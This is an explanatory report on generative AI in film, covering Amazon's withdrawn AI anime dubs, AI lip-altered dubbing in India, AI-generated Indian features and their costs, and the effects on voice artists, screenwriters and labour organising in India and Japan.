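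In late 2025 viewers noticed that Amazon was streaming English dubs labelled "AI beta" for the series *Banana Fish* and *Pet* and the film *No Game, No Life Zero*. Engadget's *Amazon halts AI anime dub 'beta' after widespread ridicule* describes the dubs as lacking emotion or convincing intonation in dramatic moments. Voice actors protested publicly. Within about five days of viewers' first posts, Amazon had removed all three English dubs and most of the Spanish ones, according to Hodgkins in *Amazon Streamed AI English Dubs on Banana Fish*. A Spanish dub of *Vinland Saga* was still available.

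*Banana Fish* had never had an English dub, so it fitted Amazon's rule. *No Game, No Life Zero* did not obviously fit, because its distributor, Sentai Filmworks, had shown it in American cinemas with a human English cast in 2017. Hodgkins found that Prime Video still credited that cast, although none of them spoke on the new soundtrack. Sentai said it had not known about the AI dub in advance, and the Japanese publisher Kadokawa said it had not approved one in any form. Better voices would not have corrected the false credits or removed the two rights-holders' grounds for complaint.

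According to *Banana Fish is Coming to Netflix With Human Voices This Time* (Carter, 2026), Amazon gave no explanation or apology and has since used human performers for its anime dubs. Netflix then took over *Banana Fish* and announced new English and French dubs with named human casts for August 2026. Amazon later kept the human voices in *Maxton Hall* and used AI on the picture.

A converted dub lets viewers hear the voice they already associate with the star, which an ordinary dub cannot do. The synthetic anime dubs had neither a familiar voice nor a good performance, and their main advantage was lower cost, which viewers had no reason to value. The poor dub of *Banana Fish* did help people who dislike reading subtitles, because it was the only English dub available, but most people who commented publicly preferred no dub.

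### Does language protect regional industries?

Indian studios increasingly make pan-India releases, which open in several Indian languages at the same time. The practice predates AI, but The Hollywood Reporter India argues that AI could make it the default, with uncertain and probably profound consequences for industries that developed behind a language barrier.

1. Most Indians prefer to watch films in their own language.
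2. This preference reserves an audience for each regional industry, and that audience supports its stars, studios and crews.
3. Ordinary dubbing removes only part of the barrier, because strange voices and mismatched lips remind viewers that a film comes from elsewhere.
4. AI removes those reminders cheaply, so studios will release every large film in all the major languages at once.
5. Regional films will then compete for the same viewers against films with much bigger budgets, and many will lose.

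The sizes of India's film industries support the idea that language barriers help local industries keep their audiences. Most Marathi speakers and many Punjabi speakers understand Hindi, so they can watch Hindi films without a dub. The Marathi and Punjabi industries each earned only about 2% of what Hindi films did in 2025. In Tamil Nadu, where far fewer people understand Hindi, the local industry is among the largest in the country. However, the southern states also have more cinemas per person and a longer history of powerful local studios, either of which could explain part of the difference.

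The claim that ordinary dubbing leaves the language barrier largely in place is weaker. Dubbed southern films took nearly a third of the Hindi box office in 2024, a year before *War 2* reached cinemas with lip movements altered throughout. Northern audiences evidently accepted ordinary dubs when they wanted to see the film. The dubbed films' share collapsed in 2025, while dubbing tools were improving, so the appeal of the year's films must have mattered far more than the technology. Even that year, they earned about ₹385 crore from Hindi audiences, four times what the whole Marathi industry took.

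Hindi films have had more trouble in the south than southern films have had in the Hindi market. In November 2026 *Ramayana* became the first Hindi film to take ₹100 crore in the south (Jagran, *Ramayana का महा रिकॉर्ड*, 2026). It had opened in five languages. After six days it had earned ₹423 crore in India after tax, with ₹326 crore from the Hindi version and nearly ₹100 crore, or about 23%, from the southern versions (Bollywood Hungama, *Ramayana Box Office LANGUAGE-WISE BREAKDOWN*, 2026). By its 27th day the film had passed ₹1,042 crore (Outlook India, *Ramayana Box Office Day 27*, 2026).

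These figures show that a Hindi film can now earn a lot in the south, but not that AI was the reason. Malhotra's account of the altered lips concerns the English version. The film also tells a story that almost everyone in India knows, and it opened at Diwali, a peak season for cinemas. Its Kannada version earned more than its Telugu one, although Telugu is normally a much larger market. The most likely reason is Yash, who plays the demon king Ravana and is the biggest star of Kannada cinema. Filmmakers were casting southern stars to sell films in the south long before AI could alter actors' lips.

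The scale is modest so far. Films in the four southern languages took about ₹5,900 crore in 2025, and ₹100 crore is around 2% of that. Local films also still competed with *Ramayana* in the Tamil market (Iyer, 2026, *Ramayana Box Office Collection*). A mythological epic with a huge budget is close to the best case for a film meant to cross languages, and ordinary Hindi dramas would probably do much worse.

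The falling number of cinema visits supports the last premise, that regional films would lose. A ticket for a dubbed epic is more likely to replace one for a local film in a shrinking market than in a growing one, where a viewer may see both. Cinemas also have few screens, and owners will give the evening shows to whichever film fills them. Mid-budget regional films are most at risk because they cost too much to survive on a small local following and have too little spectacle to compete with an epic. A Tamil star's biggest film, however, could well gain from AI dubbing.

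### The case that small-language films gain

The opposite argument is that cheaper dubbing helps films in smaller languages more than Hindi blockbusters, whose producers could always afford it. A Kannada or Malayalam film has a small home audience, and its producer may not be able to pay for good versions in four other languages. If AI makes those versions cheap, the film can reach viewers who would otherwise never have heard of it. Mandar Natekar, NeuralGarage's chief executive, describes the opportunity as making a film once and creating several native-language versions at the same time. *Ghost* fits this argument, since it took a Kannada star into three larger or comparable markets.

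AI dubbing may save too little on cinema releases to matter. Ghosh quotes a dubbing producer who puts a leading artist's fee for a theatrical film at ₹3 lakh to ₹4 lakh (a lakh is 100,000), and a dub made with voice conversion still needs that artist. The producer of a small film must also pay for publicity in each new state and persuade cinemas there to show it, and AI dubbing doesn't lower the cost of either.

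Besides the makers of *War 2* and *Krishnavataram*, NeuralGarage's press release lists eleven film companies that have adopted VisualDub. Nine of them work from Mumbai, mostly in Hindi, and the other two, Sun Pictures and Red Giant, are among the biggest companies in Tamil cinema. The list suggests that large studios have adopted lip alteration first, although NeuralGarage selected the names for publicity and may have left out smaller clients.

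The argument applies better to streaming, because a service can add a language to a film without finding cinemas to show it. Amazon's 2025 pilot covered titles that nobody would otherwise have dubbed, such as the Spanish-language *Mi Mamá Lora*. But *Maxton Hall* had already become Prime Video's most-watched international original before Amazon altered its actors' lip movements. Viewers accepted German actors with an ordinary dub or subtitles, as northern Indians accepted southern stars in 2024.

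Foreign viewers may prefer the original film even to a better dub. Western audiences preferred the uncut Hindi *Ramayana* to the English version, according to Hindustan Times' *'Why watch Bollywood without the songs'* (2026). The English version was 30 minutes shorter and viewers missed the songs, so their preference is weak evidence of what they thought of the altered lips. But it suggests that people who seek out an Indian film may want the parts that distributors cut for foreign audiences.

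Neither argument has had a fair test in India. The simplest test would be to release a film in two Telugu versions, one with an ordinary dub and one with altered lips and the star's cloned voice, and compare takings in similar towns. A studio could do this cheaply, and small producers could also use the result to decide whether the altered version was worth buying.

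## AI-written scripts and AI-generated films

Dubbing starts from a finished film, but filmmakers can also use generative AI while writing, planning and shooting, and they hand over very different amounts of the work. A screenwriter who asks a language model what a Lahore court ate in 1830 still writes the scene herself, while a director who types a description and accepts the resulting clip leaves the faces, lighting and movement to the software. Indian companies use "AI film" for anything from a feature that is half live action to one made without a camera, so a claim about what AI films cost, or how audiences like them, depends on which kind the speaker means.

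### How much people leave to the software

Writers who use AI for research or translation stay in control, because they can check a fact or rewrite a line that the model got wrong. Software that assesses scripts has more influence when producers trust its estimates and use them to help decide which films to make. Studios are exploring tools that learn from large numbers of scripts and estimate how much money a new one might earn, according to the Indian government's Press Information Bureau in *Frames of the Future* (2026).

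Filmmakers use generated images instead of sketches when planning, as Siddharth Diwan did for his golden moonlight. Audiences never see these images, so errors such as a sixth finger on a background actor do no harm.

Other films combine generated images with filmed ones. Guhan Senniappan planned a two-and-a-half-minute AI sequence for his Tamil film *Weapon*, the South China Morning Post reported. In the Hindi film *IRaH* (2024), AI and conventional effects supplied about 60% of the visuals, and the actor Rohit Bose Roy had to react to a helicopter that was not there on an empty set, according to ThePrint's *Pouty heroines, perfect palaces*. The Mumbai production company Abundantia plans to make *Jai Santoshi Mata*, a devotional feature, half in live action and half with AI, according to exchange4media's *High Costs, Long Timelines* (2025).

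Established directors now talk openly about using AI. Karthik Dandu, who directed the Telugu star Naga Chaitanya in *Vrushakarma*, called AI cost-effective and the future of film, according to Hindustan Times' *Vrushakarma director Karthik Dandu admits using AI in Naga Chaitanya-starrer* (2026). Audiences gave the film mixed reviews, but opinions of a whole film are weak evidence about its AI shots. Karan Malhotra, known for the Hindi film *Agneepath*, made a part-AI short called *Kesar* and advised "Don't be scared of AI" in Bollywood Hungama's *Agneepath fame Karan Malhotra on making hybrid AI film Kesar* (2026). The technology company Artlist screened the short at its own Indian launch, a promotional event.

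In a fully AI-generated film, software makes nearly every image. *Naisha*, a Hindi romance, is 95% AI-generated, according to Semafor's *Bollywood embraces AI tools for moviemaking* (2026). There is no agreed threshold separating such films from those made partly with AI. Promoters billed *Mahabharat: Ek Dharmayudh*, a 2025 series, as India's first fully AI-produced web series, while the Press Information Bureau says AI tools enhanced its visuals, recreated its battles and added depth to its characters.

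### The scripts are still mostly human

ThePrint reports that Indian writers use ChatGPT to draft stories, though according to the Screenwriters Association, most do not have a language model write the script itself. The director Shekhar Kapur had ChatGPT write a script for the sequel to his 1983 film *Masoom* and concluded that ChatGPT was less creative than he was. His trial dates from 2025 or earlier, and language models have improved a lot since, so it is weak evidence about what they can write now.

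The makers of generated films offer better evidence of current habits, because they have as few scruples about AI as anyone in the industry. Most of them did the writing themselves. Rahi Anil Barve, the director of the horror film *Tumbbad*, used a 60-page screenplay for his generated feature *Mann Pishach*. Prataya Saha, who made the short *Kaliyug Rising: The Revenge*, told Datta (2026), in *AI Meets Indian Mythology*, that he wrote the script with pen and paper and thinks nobody should use AI before production starts. *Maharaja in Denims* adapts a 2014 novel by Khushwant Singh, and Gurdeep Singh Pall, the former Microsoft executive producing it with him, told ThePrint that the screenplay, dialogue and music need more human work than the images do. Directors who generate their images with AI have a motive to stress that the story is theirs, so these accounts may understate how much AI helped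 with the writing.

Generating a script also saves a producer little money, because a writer costs far less than sets, crowds, effects and stars. Generating a battle scene, by contrast, can cut crores from a budget. This will remain true even if language models come to write as well as Kapur.

### How a generated film is made

Filmmakers start by breaking a script into a list of shots. They then choose reference images of every character and place and include them with each request to the video model. Without these images, the same description can produce a different-looking character in each clip, because the model generates clips separately and partly at random. Semafor's *Indian startup eyes AI film project* (2024) named this inconsistency as an obstacle for *Maharaja in Denims*.

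The director Vivek Anchalia and his team created the heroine of *Naisha* by typing in her age, ethnicity, body type, hair colour and eye shape, then refining the results in seven or eight programs. They might make a still image in Midjourney and then animate it in Luma, a video generator.

Movement is the hardest thing to specify in words. Anchalia wanted a shot outside a theatre in which the hero holds Naisha from behind, lets go and leaves on one side, and she turns at just the right moment. He spent hours getting the still image right, but he couldn't get any program to produce the video, and he dropped the shot. Actors would have managed it in a few takes. When a director works from typed descriptions, the film is therefore partly determined by what the software can make.

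Motion capture gives some of that control back. At Galleri5, the AI studio of the talent agency Collective Artists Network, sensor suits record actors' movements in three dimensions while smartphones record their facial expressions. The studio feeds both into its AI system, which draws the god or princess over the performance, according to The Business Standard. The finished scene keeps the actor's timing and gestures but not their face, so a motion-capture performer has much the same difficulty over credit as a session singer whose performance is heard in a cloned voice.

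People often supply the sound as well. Human actors voiced the main parts in *Naisha*, and software voiced some minor ones. Sukhwinder Singh, a well-known playback singer, sings the title song of *Maharaja in Denims* because Indians "watch music rather than just listen to it", Khushwant Singh said in *The race is on to produce the first hit AI-generated Bollywood film* (2026), an AFP report in Dawn.

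The last stage is editing, and much of it is fixing inconsistencies. A character's face or the shape of a room can change in the middle of a scene. Saha says he and his collaborator, the cinematographer Ankush Deva, constantly had to correct the lighting and movements to keep one clip continuous with the next.

These films took more labour than "AI-generated" suggests. Anchalia told The Federal in 2025 that he had spent 1,500 hours working with AI on the 75-minute *Naisha*, or about 20 hours per finished minute. Saha needed almost seven hours to write the prompt for every 30 seconds of *Kaliyug Rising*, or almost 14 hours per minute before editing. The figures are surprisingly close, given that the two men used different tools more than a year apart.

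### Which films have reached an audience

At least five Indian features have been billed as some version of the "first AI film". The small ones were finished, but most of the more ambitious ones planned for cinemas have missed their release dates.

The Kannada film *Love You* was an early AI-generated feature. Narasimha Murthy, a temple priest from a village near Bengaluru, made the 95-minute film in six months with 30 AI tools and no hired actors, technicians or musicians, according to Eastern Eye's *Kannada priest makes India's first AI film without actors or crew*. The film cost about ₹10 lakh, and India's film certification board passed it for release.

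*Naisha* was due to open in May 2025. Anchalia postponed it to rework the images with better tools, aiming for December, but there was still no report of a release by December 2026. The makers of *Maharaja in Denims* planned to release it by the end of 2025, then in the summer of 2026. They have rebuilt the film three times and now plan to release it in April 2027, according to Manga (2026) in *AI Film inspired by Sikh Ruler set for April 2027 Release*.

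The largest project, *Chiranjeevi Hanuman – The Eternal*, comes from Abundantia and Collective. It was due for release on Hanuman Jayanti, the god's birthday festival, in spring 2026 (The Hollywood Reporter India, *Chiranjeevi Hanuman*, 2025). According to Aaglave's *Mythological Slates Expand*, the makers missed that date because the music and the edit were unfinished, and moved the film to late 2026, after *Ramayana*. *Ramayana* opened in November, but by early December there was no report that *Chiranjeevi Hanuman* had opened. A Tamil film, *Avira*, may be released first. It is scheduled for 25 December, and the Tamil newspaper Daily Thanthi (2026) bills it as the first full-length AI film to reach Indian cinemas.

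Two of these delays happened because the AI tools kept improving. Singh told AFP that his team kept wanting to use the latest technology, because "what was made before didn't look as appealing", and that each new version meant paying for the software again. Anchalia's invented heroine appeared in a jewellery advertisement that looked much better than his trailer, and he had to bring the film up to the same standard. Unlike camera footage, generated footage goes out of date during editing as long as the tools keep improving at this speed, so a filmmaker who waits for the best version may never finish.

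Few AI-generated films have been released in cinemas, so most of the evidence on how audiences respond comes from the series *Mahabharat*. Collective's series began in October 2025 on JioHotstar and on Waves, the public broadcaster's streaming service, and ran on Doordarshan television from November. JioHotstar counted more than 6.5 million views at its debut and at least 26.5 million by early 2026, though someone who watched ten episodes probably counts as ten views. An earlier television version drew 200 million viewers between 1988 and 1990, when few Indian households had another channel.

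IMDb users gave the series an average of 1.4 out of 10. The lowest possible score is 1, so if this is a plain average, at least 60% of voters must have given that score. The voting looks partly like a protest, since even viewers who dislike a programme usually disagree about how bad it is. But reviewers also named specific faults, including poor lip-sync, low-quality sequences and unnatural styling. Alok Jain, a senior executive at JioStar, which runs the service, called the response a mixture of appreciation and "healthy debate". He said JioStar is exploring original stories in the same format, so the company evidently gives more weight to viewing figures than to ratings.

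The re-edited *Raanjhanaa* sold well in August 2025, but nearly all of it was camera footage of popular actors, so its sales are weak evidence for the appeal of generated actors. ThePrint's reporter noticed that when a character in the *Maharaja in Denims* trailer wakes from a nightmare, his chest does not move. Viewers may tolerate such flaws in a two-minute clip but tire of them over two hours.

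Short, very cheap films have had a warmer reception, mainly from people already interested in the technology. Saha and Deva's first film, *Kaliyug Rising: The Beginning*, came ninth among more than 8,000 entries in a competition run by Higgsfield, a company that sells AI video tools. Barve announced *Mann Pishach* for release directly on YouTube on 18 March 2026, according to CineJosh's *Acclaimed Filmmaker Shot Film With AI In 33K Budget* (2026). The film has no ticket sales to measure its success by, and Barve instead hoped to inspire "even a single struggling actor".

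### A fifth of the cost and a quarter of the time

The best-known estimate of the savings is still that of Rahul Regulapati, the head of Galleri5, who put the cost of making mythology and fantasy with AI at a fifth of the usual amount. Vikram Malhotra, the founder of Abundantia, gave exchange4media a looser estimate, saying that AI "could" save 50% to 90% of the budget compared with traditional effects or live action. Regulapati's figure falls within that range, but the range is too wide to support it much.

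Both men have a financial stake in the answer. Abundantia has announced an investment in an $11 million AI studio, and Malhotra expects content made wholly or partly with AI to bring in a third of the company's revenue within three years. In October 2026 the company began turning its AI division, aiOn, into a separate studio, according to Bollywood Hungama's *Vikram Malhotra on Abundantia Entertainment evolving their AI division aiOn* (2026). Producers will not publish what their AI films cost, citing contracts with their technology partners, so outsiders cannot check the savings.

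How much AI saves depends on which live-action film it is compared with. Industry insiders told exchange4media that a high-quality mythological film with a major star costs ₹150 crore to ₹400 crore, and a fifth of that is ₹30 crore to ₹80 crore. But a generated Hanuman has no star, and a producer could also save the star's fee by hiring an unknown actor, so the fair comparison is with a live-action film without a star. An extreme example from 2026 shows that a cheap film about Hanuman can be made without AI. The devotional drama *Hanuman Ansh* had no stars and few effects and cost about ₹2 crore, according to Kumar's (2026) article *మంచి ఛాన్స్ వదిలేసిన బ్లాక్ బస్టర్* on the Telugu site Gulte. By late September it had taken more than ₹350 crore.

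Independent filmmakers' estimates vary with the baseline too. Anchalia told ThePrint that *Naisha* would have cost more than ₹70 crore by ordinary methods but cost under 5% of that, or less than ₹3.5 crore, with AI. Semafor put the film at 15% of a traditional Bollywood budget. Both percentages could describe the same ₹3.5 crore if Semafor's typical film costs about ₹23 crore, though the reworking may also have raised the cost. Singh says *Maharaja in Denims* cost a tenth of the usual amount, a figure he repeated in April 2026, before the latest delay. ThePrint quotes the South China Morning Post as saying it cost a sixth of an estimated $6 million.

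The lowest budgets leave out most of the labour. Barve put the total cost of *Mann Pishach* at ₹33,000 in a post quoted in India TV's *Mann Pishach* (2026). The 80-minute film took nearly four months. He recorded two actors on mobile phones and built the rest on a home computer from hand-drawn storyboards, Photoshop, generative tools and an effects program. That sum cannot include a normal wage for him or the actors. The saving is real for a director who has more time than money, but a studio that paid its staff could not repeat it. Roy's account of *IRaH* suggests something similar. The director spent more than a year on post-production, and Roy said that without an effects and AI unit of his own the work could have cost more than the film's entire production budget.

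The claim about time is easier to test, because release dates are public. Malhotra planned to finish each of his films in 10 to 12 months, whereas a mythological feature usually takes two to three years. Even if he had managed this, each film would have taken between just over a quarter and half of the usual time, so Regulapati's figure of a quarter matches only the most favourable end. *Chiranjeevi Hanuman* was still unreleased in early December 2026, more than 15 months after it was announced. That is already between two-fifths and two-thirds of the usual time, and work may well have started before the announcement. A team has been working on *Maharaja in Denims* since 2023 or 2024, so it will take about as long as an ordinary epic or longer.

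Regulapati may still be right about his own studio. Producers working to a fixed broadcast date, as on *Mahabharat*, cannot wait for better tools, and Galleri5 has motion-capture equipment and trained staff. The ratings of *Mahabharat* also matter, since a production that costs a fifth as much is worthwhile only if people keep watching.

### Why the big companies started with gods

Individual filmmakers started with a romance, a horror film and an adaptation of a novel about a teenager who believes he is a reincarnated Sikh king. Companies with more money then turned to mythology. Collective alone is planning eight AI-generated titles about deities including Hanuman, Krishna, Durga and Kali.

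The most obvious reason to make mythological films with AI is that it saves money on armies, palaces and flying gods. The images are also easier to get right. Singh argues that mythological and science-fiction films suit the tools because their characters' faces are less defined, while his own team "chose the toughest" path, realism. Viewers have no photograph of Hanuman to compare with the screen, but Singh's film needed a believable Sikh ruler and believable Punjabis of the 1980s, from models trained on few images of either. Indian devotional prints have also long given gods smooth, glowing skin, so the gloss that makes a generated teenager look false may look right on Krishna. Animation also avoids realism, and the media company Zee's Bullet platform has used it for *The Dwarka Project*. Indiablooms' *India's first AI-led anime film is here* (2026) describes the film as a feature created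 entirely with the platform's own AI system. Its trailer appeared in August.

Mythological stories cost nothing to license, and audiences come for the god, so the lack of a star matters less than in a romance. Demand also looks dependable. Singh says wealthy temple trusts have emailed him about commissioning mythological films. The Hindi director Anurag Kashyap, who worries about the lack of limits on AI, told Reuters that studios would use it for mythologicals because "our audience is a sucker for it".

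The response to *Mahabharat* suggests that Kashyap underrates the audience. People who grew up with the 1988 series have firm ideas about how its heroes should look and behave, and some reviewers thought that the AI version lacked authenticity. Devotion draws viewers but also makes them harder to please. It is also unclear whether they pay for spectacle, since *Hanuman Ansh* earned hundreds of crores with hardly any. That film's appeal was still limited, as its Telugu dub struggled to reach ₹3 crore in the two Telugu-speaking states, according to Prakash (2026) in *'Hanuman Ansh' Crashes in Telugu States*, while the film had reportedly passed ₹400 crore in the Hindi market.

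## Lost work and labour disputes

Much of the money that producers save by generating an epic film with AI would have gone to wages. A producer who generates an army doesn't pay the extras, tailors, carpenters and drivers needed to film one. But voice artists lost work first, because companies could sell synthetic speech several years before audiences would watch synthetic actors.

### What a voice artist can lose

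AI can eliminate a job entirely. A company that needs a voice for a user manual can type the script into a program instead of hiring anyone. Ghazal Khanna, who has dubbed Netflix series in India, told The Hollywood Reporter India that dubbing an advertisement with AI also takes work away from the studio, the dubbing coordinator, the dubbing director and often the engineer.

Voice conversion can cut dubbing jobs even when people still perform the lines. In Scroll's *If AI takes over, we are finished* (about 2024), Ganesh Divekar, president of the Association of Voice Artists, said that a film with ten major characters and several minor ones usually needs 30 or 40 artists for each new language. He said two men and two women could do it all with voice conversion. One-line parts would probably go first, such as the doctor who says the patient can't be saved. Beginners earn their living from these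 parts, going from studio to studio for a couple of thousand rupees.

Artists can also keep their jobs but earn less. When AI converts the voice in a dub, the artist still performs every line, but the client can argue that the performance is worth less without the artist's own voice. The dubbing producer Rajashrie Sharma told Ghosh that she expects clients to make this argument.

The third loss is recognition. Amarinder Singh Sodhi, the association's general secretary, is the Hindi voice of Hawkeye in the *Avengers* films, and a reputation like that helps an artist get the next job. The artists who performed Hrithik Roshan's lines for the Telugu *War 2* cannot build one in the same way, because audiences heard Roshan's voice instead of theirs. A screen credit would help them, but less than having a voice that audiences recognise.

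Finally, companies can use an artist's recordings to train the AI that replaces them. The association's lawyer, Akshay Shetty, told Scroll about a woman hired by a car company for what she thought was a navigation system recording. She had no contract, and the script was random words and passages from a novel. She later realised she had been training an AI voice.

### How good the Indian estimates are

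Sodhi told Ghosh that a voice actor who used to do 15 to 20 narration and corporate projects a month now does six or seven, a fall of 53% to 70%. These figures don't cover film dubbing. Khanna estimates that AI has replaced 70% to 80% of the brand voices in major Indian television and video commercials. She puts average pay at about ₹3,000 a day. If each project brings one day's pay, the monthly income of the voice actor Sodhi described would have fallen from between ₹45,000 and ₹60,000 to about ₹20,000.

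Both estimates come from people in the trade, who know it well but also have a reason to sound the alarm. Sodhi did not say which artists he meant. His association has about 1,000 of the business's 20,000 freelancers as members, and they may be busier than the rest. Khanna's figure is a share of major commercials only, not of income.

Shetty said that advertising and corporate work for artists was declining while those sectors were growing, which suggests that a general slump did not cause the fall. In *AI Has a Voice. Artists Are Losing Theirs* (Duggal, 2026), the actor who voices Deadpool in Hindi similarly said that projects are moving to AI voices "because they are cheaper and faster", though they don't sound better. It is therefore fairly certain that artists are losing work, but how much is unclear. Nobody appears to have published a survey or payroll count of voice work in India, and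 a payroll count would miss freelancers. Dubbing studios' invoices for the past five years would resolve most of the uncertainty.

The talent agency Tulsea and the research firm Ormax Media surveyed 254 screenwriters for Ormax Media's *The Right Draft 2026* (2026). Of these, 74% felt that producers paid them unfairly, up from 63% in 2023, and 41% used AI tools at least sometimes, according to MediaNews4U's *74% of screenwriters feel they are not paid fairly* (2026). The survey measured opinions about pay, not pay itself. A majority also said AI was being used as a negotiating tool, according to The Hollywood Reporter India's *Indian Screenwriters Sound a Distress Call as New Report Reveals Worsening Pay*.

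In 2023, when few producers could have threatened writers with a chatbot, nearly two-thirds of writers already felt underpaid, so AI can explain at most part of their discontent. Bollywood production has also slowed. Roopal Rashomani Kewalya, who has written for Netflix, said in The Hollywood Reporter India's *Bollywood Writers Battle Mental Health, Cruel Contracts, Contemplate Quitting Amid Historic Slowdown* that she had received one screenwriting call since January and wrote web content and advertising jingles to get by. Language models now do that sort of side work cheaply. The Screenwriters Association reports that research, transcription and translation work, which used to support beginners, has declined because of AI. The same writer may therefore lose screenwriting jobs to the slump and side work to AI.

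### A dubbing fee, worked through

Sharma put a lead dubbing artist's fee for a cinema film at ₹3 lakh to ₹4 lakh. An artist who earns ₹3.5 lakh a film and dubs six films a year makes ₹21 lakh. Suppose producers switch to voice conversion and pay her 60% of her old fee to work as a guide performer. The 60% is an assumption, since nobody has published real rates. She would then earn ₹2.1 lakh a film, or ₹12.6 lakh a year. Each film would take her as long as before, and she would have to dub ten a year to earn ₹21 lakh again.

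M.G. Srinivas, who sells voice cloning, says this will not happen, because conversion needs a highly skilled artist. He is probably right that producers will have to pay for skill. But a Telugu star's established Hindi dubbing artist can now ask for higher pay than a newcomer partly because audiences expect that voice. Once software supplies the star's own timbre, the producer can hire any good actor with a suitable range, and the established artist loses that advantage.

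A different problem arises when an artist records in one language and software produces the others. Aditya Mathur, the channel voice of Nickelodeon in India, told Ghosh that a client who uses his English recording in several languages should pay him for each. The table shows what that would mean for a film in four languages, excluding software costs.

| Arrangement | Artist who records | Three other artists together | Producer's total |
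|---|---|---|---|
| Four artists, one language each | ₹3.5 lakh | ₹10.5 lakh | ₹14 lakh |
| One recording, one fee | ₹3.5 lakh | nothing | ₹3.5 lakh |
| One recording, half a fee for each extra language | ₹8.75 lakh | nothing | ₹8.75 lakh |
| One recording, a full fee for each language | ₹14 lakh | nothing | ₹14 lakh |

Mathur's rule is fair to the artist who records, but at the full rate it removes the producer's reason to use AI. At any lower rate, the producer saves money and the recording artist does well, but the other three artists lose their work. Individual bargaining will tend towards the half-fee arrangement, since both the producer and the recording artist gain from it. Only an organisation that also represented the other three would object.

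Voice artists who take lead roles are the best paid in the trade. An ordinary voice artist earning ₹3,000 a day needs almost four months of daily work to earn the fee for one lead role.

### Why India had no equivalent of the 2023 strikes

American screenwriters and actors went on strike in 2023. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for four months and won a three-year agreement under which performers must approve how studios use their voices. The writers' latest contract runs until May 2030 and keeps the 2023 terms except where the 2026 negotiations changed them, according to the writers' union (WGA, 2026).

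A strike works when the employer cannot get the work done elsewhere. American studios bargain jointly with unions that cover most professional writers and actors, so a strike stops production. In India, if every member of the Association of Voice Artists refused to work, clients could call the other 19,000 freelancers. The association exists to push for fair wages, settle payment disputes and arrange medical benefits, and it has no national agreement. Artists also work in more than ten languages for separate industries, so a Tamil producer has little reason to fear a stoppage in Mumbai.

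Synthetic voices further weaken the threat of a strike. A strike by narrators would have little effect on a company that already uses software to narrate its manuals. Film dubbing artists still have some bargaining power because cinema needs acted performances, but that power shrinks as the software improves. Around 2024 the dubbing producer Ashim Samanta could not bear more than two minutes of an Israeli company's AI dub. Since then studios have released whole films with converted voices. Ankur Javeri, the Hindi voice of Goku in *Dragon Ball Z*, wants unions from other post-production trades to join the voice artists and bargain collectively as the Americans did.

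Indian film workers can strike, as Telugu film crews did for more than two weeks in August 2025, winning a pay rise. That dispute was about wages, not AI, and crews are harder to replace than narrators, at least for now.

Indian screenwriters have a union but lack the power to impose terms. The Screenwriters Association has long tried to persuade producers to accept a minimum basic contract, but contracts still heavily favour producers and platforms, according to Outlook India's *Bigger Competition, Lesser Voices*. In the 1970s, when producers denied the writers Salim Khan and Javed Akhtar credit on the posters for *Zanjeer*, the pair had to paint their names on posters across Mumbai. Few writers could risk doing the same. Much of the industry is enthusiastic about AI, including directors whose support a strike would need.

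### What Indian artists have asked for and won

The Association of Voice Artists has mainly taught its members to bargain. It tells them to find out what a recording is for, how long the client may use it and in how many media. It also advises them to refuse auditions that use random scripts, which may be a way of collecting training data, and to charge a great deal if they sign away their voices permanently. Sodhi said it would be a victory if even one member benefited.

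This advice helps artists who can afford to turn down work. The voiceover artist Vijayan Menon told Scroll that he could refuse to hand over sample recordings, but that those starting out might need the money. Without a minimum fee, an artist who follows the advice can lose the job to someone who needs the money more. By late 2026 the association had no binding agreement on AI comparable to SAG-AFTRA's.

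Screenwriters have asked for consent and payment when companies train models on their work, and the government is consulting on that question. They are also pursuing royalties. Most are paid only once, however long a film keeps earning, and an association set up to collect royalties for them was recruiting members in 2026, according to The Hollywood Reporter India's *Inside the High-Stakes Push to Make Indian Screenwriters’ Royalties a Reality*. Royalties would also help with AI, because a writer who shares in later earnings loses less when a producer cuts the initial fee.

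In November 2026 the Telugu actor and producer Vishnu Manchu asked who gives consent when AI recreates an actor's voice, face and whole performance: the actor, the producer, the studio or nobody. He told Duggal that Hollywood was writing protections into contracts while India had none. That month another Telugu star, Chiranjeevi, and his son Ram Charan met the home minister, Amit Shah, who promised to examine the matter urgently. Chiranjeevi then submitted a memorandum asking for stronger safeguards against AI misuse, deepfakes and digital impersonation, according to IANS's *Chiranjeevi seeks strong safeguards against AI misuse, deepfakes* (2026), but no new rule has followed so far.

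Stars such as Chiranjeevi can get a meeting with a minister more easily than dubbing artists can, but the two groups want different things. A consent rule lets a star refuse a clone or charge for it. It does not help the guide performer, whose voice the clone replaces on the soundtrack when the star consents. Guide performers need a minimum fee and a credit, which the stars are not campaigning for.

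### Japan's voice actors

Japanese voice actors have a kind of union that their Indian colleagues lack. The Japan Actors Union is about 60 years old, bargains collectively and has more than 2,600 members, about 2,100 of them voice actors. Yuko Sasaki, one of its directors, told a Japanese justice ministry hearing in May 2026 that the American strike of 2023 had prompted the union to act on AI, according to the minutes.

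In October 2024, twenty-six well-known voice actors launched a campaign called No More Unauthorized Generative AI. The campaign objected to unauthorised and unpaid copying but not to all voice cloning, according to SoraNews24's *26 anime voice actors and actresses form group to speak out* (2024). This limited objection kept the group together. Yuki Kaji, a member, runs his own voice AI project, and the actor Megumi Ogata told the ministry that her colleagues disagree about AI but all reject unauthorised use.

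The next month the Japan Actors Union and two associations of talent agencies went further in a joint statement, *生成AIに関する音声業界三団体の主張* (2024). They asked producers not to use AI voices in anime or dubbed foreign films, to label synthetic voices, and to stop buying unlimited use of a voice for one payment. Voice artists in India have made such demands largely alone, whereas in Japan the agencies that earn from the actors' work also signed.

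Takedown requests brought the most concrete results. In July 2025 the American site Fish Audio removed 128 voice models at the union's request. In September the union checked 60 of the 129 voices on Nijivoice, a Japanese service, with the actors it suspected they came from. The actors said that 18 were their own voices and another 35 were extremely close, and none had given permission for these 53. Nijivoice closed in February 2026, still denying that it had infringed anyone's rights. Sasaki called the takedowns the union's only success so far, but suspicious models have since reappeared on Fish Audio.

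In September 2026 a Tokyo court recognised a right to one's own voice for the first time in Japan, according to AsiaOne's *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (2026). Two weeks later the Japan Actors Union published guidelines that require separate consent for training a model, generating speech and publishing it. They also treat a generated voice as a new form of performance for which companies must pay (Đorđe P, *Japan Actors Union reveals new guidelines to combat unauthorized AI voice cloning*, 2026). No agreement may last longer than a year, according to the Russian film site Film Pro. The guidelines are not law, so companies can still ignore them.

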